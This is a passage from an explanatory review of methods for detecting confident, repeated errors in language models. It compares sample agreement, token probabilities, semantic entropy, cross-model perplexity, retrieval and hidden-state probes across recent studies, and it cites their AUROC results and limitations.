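Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested newer models on harder questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Students on a computer science course sampled 50 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, and Ding later sampled ten per question from three Claude models. The last column of the table is calculated from the other three.

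| Model | Accuracy of the most common answer | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Wrong answers among those | Share of all errors with at least 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 88% | 36% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other more often than GPT-4.1 mini's but were no more accurate, so agreement was a weaker sign of correctness. Claude Opus 4.7 showed a similar pattern compared with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right more often (63%) and wrong on only 20% of its high-agreement answers. The Claude results come from just 48 questions.

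Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate the problem. They have only three wrong options, and a model can repeat an answer because it favours that answer's position in the list. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini chose option D only about 15% of the time, even after Ding shuffled the options. Some of the official answers also appear to be wrong or ambiguous.

On easier questions, the evidence is mixed. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a law school admission test and reports that the models typically repeated their few errors in all five samples. But on a larger set of tests, taking the majority answer raised GPT-5's accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0%. Majority voting therefore corrected about 60% of the errors in GPT-5's first answers, and disagreement between samples could have revealed those errors.

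Token probabilities miss confident errors too. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, trained six small open models to say "I'm not sure" when the average log-probability of an answer was low. This worked about as well as the same training with correctness labels. However, they report that on 36% of all questions, the answer was wrong but its log-probability was too high to flag.

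That percentage must come from a lenient cut-off. In the paper's main comparison, the trained models answered only about 2% to 7% of questions wrongly, but they declined to answer 62% to 92%. If users will accept that many refusals, a stricter cut-off can catch many fairly confident errors, though not those with the same score as right answers.

### When myths vary less than truths

Confident errors should be hardest to detect on TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested their activation-variance detector on it, using ten sampled answers from Llama-3.3-70B. The detector's AUROC was 0.27, so it usually gave true answers a higher risk score than false ones. They attribute this to the low variance of confident myths, and note that reversing the scores would give an AUROC of 0.73.

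A user without labelled answers could not tell that the scores needed reversing. The same detector scored 0.82 on HaluBench, where reversing its scores would have ruined its performance.

The explanation about myths is plausible but incomplete. The variances go into a probe trained on labelled TruthfulQA answers, and that probe should learn that low variance indicates a myth. The reversal may instead come from how the researchers split the data. Each of the 817 questions appears twice, once with a true answer and once with a false one. The researchers say they balanced the split by label, but they don't mention keeping each pair together. If the two copies had similar variances, a probe that had memorised one as "true" would tend to classify the other as "true" too, even though it is false. The answers also came from the dataset, so their labels don't describe what Llama-3.3-70B would have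 said. The 0.27 shows that a variation signal can reverse, but it isn't a reliable measure of how myths affect detectors in use.

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) tested semantic entropy on answers that Qwen3-14B wrote itself to 200 TruthfulQA questions. The AUROC was about 0.51, which indicates no signal rather than a reversed one. Replacing the entailment model with one six times larger made no difference.

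### What post-training does to the answers

Developers build a chatbot in stages. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers, and preference tuning trains it to favour higher-rated answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common form of preference tuning.

When a base model answers the same question many times, the share of answers that agree is a good estimate of how likely the most common answer is to be right. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often its most common answer is right.

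They argue that pre-training produces this calibration as a side effect:

1. Suppose a model's confidence is 70% on a set of questions but it is right on only 60% of them.
2. Lowering the probability of its favourite answer on those questions would improve its predictions of the training text.
3. Pre-training rewards any such improvement, so it should already have made the easy ones.
4. This improvement is easy only if the model can tell from the question alone how its answers will be distributed.

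Step 4 may fail for a model that works through a problem before answering, because the model may not be able to predict its final answer at the start. In that case, the argument no longer applies. The argument also doesn't cover preference tuning or reinforcement learning, because they reward something other than predicting text.

More than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters largely agreed with the theory. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated on trivia and mathematics, whatever their size. Post-trained models were often overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the version trained only with supervised fine-tuning stayed fairly well calibrated, but the version also trained with DPO did not.

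A semantically calibrated model makes few confident errors, because an answer whose meaning recurs in 95% of its samples is wrong only about 5% of the time. By contrast, GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers on GPQA were wrong 48% of the time. Calibration is averaged over a dataset, however, so even a well-calibrated base model could be confidently wrong on questions chosen because they attract popular misconceptions.

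Post-training can also directly reduce the variety of answers. Liu measured the share of TruthfulQA questions on which all ten sampled answers fell into one group. For Qwen3-14B, it was 1.0% in the base model and 28.5% in the instruction-tuned version. In another family, it rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. For Tulu-3, which had both DPO and reinforcement learning, it was only 0.5%. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on how developers train the model.

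These percentages are rough. The grouping compared pairs of letters rather than meanings, so it could merge a sentence containing "1998" with a similar one containing "1997" and separate two paraphrases. Raising the answer limit from 40 to 200 tokens also reduced the share from 32% to 8% on 50 questions, although the paper reports 33.5% at 200 tokens on a larger set.

On questions where all ten answers form one group, semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, reached 0.60 on these questions. Raising the temperature helped only a little. In a small test, 38% of questions still produced a single group at a temperature of 1.5.

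The effect of reasoning is harder to isolate. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models became underconfident when they reasoned through mathematics problems. The most common answer was nearly always right, but many samples disagreed with it, which would cause false alarms rather than missed errors. Instruction-trained models were underconfident on elementary problems and overconfident on harder ones. Ding reported that the share of high-agreement answers that were wrong fell from 39% to 28% when GPT-4.1 mini wrote out its reasoning on GPQA.

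Those results concern reasoning in the prompt. For models trained to reason, Liu cites an analysis in which reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers made individual tokens more varied but final answers less varied. If that holds widely, reasoning models will write many different solutions that lead to the same wrong answer.

### Rephrasing the question

Asking a question in several ways can detect an error without labels if the error depends on the wording. All the errors that Simhi and colleagues studied depend on it, because the model had answered the plain version of each question correctly. They also compared two distracting settings, using semantic entropy to measure the model's certainty. Only 7% to 27% of the errors made with certainty in at least one setting were made with certainty in both, though this overlap was greater than chance.

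Errors should survive rephrasing more often when they come from something false the model has learned. Ding's students wrote their own prompts, and GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for at least one student on 50% of the GPQA questions and for every student who tried the question on 28%. Changing the prompt therefore failed to expose more than half of these errors, although only two or three students tried each question on average and the question itself stayed the same.

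Shuffling the options is a useful version of this check for multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1 kept the same answer across orders on only 56% of questions, and GPT-4.1 mini on 35%. Neither study measured how well a change of answer predicts an error, so there is no AUROC to compare with those of other detectors.

### Asking a second model

A second model may not share the first one's mistakes. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have it read the question and the answer, and measure how improbable it finds the answer:

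cross-model perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ log P₂(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, x)]

The score is the perplexity of the first model's answer, calculated from the second model's probability for each token (P₂). In the paper's example, Llama-3-8B confidently but wrongly states that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability, which raises the score. The second model doesn't have to generate any text, and nobody has to label any answers.

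On MMLU's exam questions, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy. The largest gain came from checking OLMo-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, which raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.90. But on TriviaQA with supporting passages, Qwen's perplexity scored 0.77 on Llama-3-8B's answers, while Llama's own perplexity scored 0.89. The second model's uncertainty worked better than its perplexity there. Choosing between these two signals on a new dataset would require some labelled answers. The tests also didn't separate repeated errors from other errors, so they don't show how many repeated errors the method catches.

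Checking one model's answers against another's can't catch errors that both models make. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. Ding found much more overlap. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on a GPQA question, they chose the same wrong option 10 times out of 14, about twice the rate expected by chance. With Claude Opus 4.7, it was 6 out of 12.

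These figures use different denominators. If GPT-4.1 got about half of the 46 shared questions wrong, Sonnet shared roughly 40% of those errors and Opus about a quarter. Both rates are still well above 9.6%, but with four options, two models can easily pick the same wrong answer. Stronger models trained on similar text may also increasingly make the same mistakes.

A second model can also give an explicit verdict on whether text contains hallucinations, but its confidence may be no more reliable than the first model's. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna gave such verdicts, and their errors were most common at the highest level of confidence. Another model, clef, made only 10% of its errors at a confidence of 0.9 or more.

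### Looking up the answer

Retrieval gives the model documents to answer from instead of its memory, so it can correct an error however often the model repeats it. It needs a trustworthy source but no labelled answers. In Liu's tests on 100 HotpotQA questions, supplying the documents raised Qwen3-14B's word-overlap F1 score from 0.12 to 0.78. This is close to a best case, because the dataset comes with the relevant documents. A real system has to find them, and might find a page that contains the same error.

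In the same test, token entropy predicted which questions would benefit from retrieval with an AUROC of 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. A company that tries to save money by looking up only the answers the model is unsure about will miss the confident errors, which most need looking up.

Liu also used an entailment model to check TruthfulQA answers against reference answers, and got an AUROC of 0.58. Reference answers are labels, so this result isn't evidence for a label-free check.

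### Reading hidden states

Supervised probes have done best on repeated errors. The table averages the AUROCs that Tan and colleagues report for four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. Each test set contained right answers and only one kind of error.

| Detector | Uses correctness labels? | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
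| Semantic entropy | No | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | No | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | No | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | Yes | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | Yes | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Two-model probe trained on the other dataset | Yes | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Two-model probe trained on the same dataset | Yes | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The two-model probe combines an ordinary probe with a second one that reads another model's hidden states for the same answer. The other model can be small. For Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors on SciQ, adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845, and using a 70-billion-parameter one instead raised it to 0.879.

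These results complicate the case for label-free detection. When tested on a dataset it was not trained on, the ordinary probe lost about 6 points on repeated errors and 2 on varying ones, but it still matched semantic entropy on varying errors and beat it by 29 points on repeated ones.

The test gave the probes one advantage, because each was trained on the same kind of error it had to find, while a company collecting labelled answers would have a mixture. Both datasets also consist of short factual questions. The probes' lead on repeated errors is large enough that it probably doesn't depend entirely on this design, but a probe trained mostly on confabulations might learn to detect uncertainty and miss many of the errors that semantic entropy misses.
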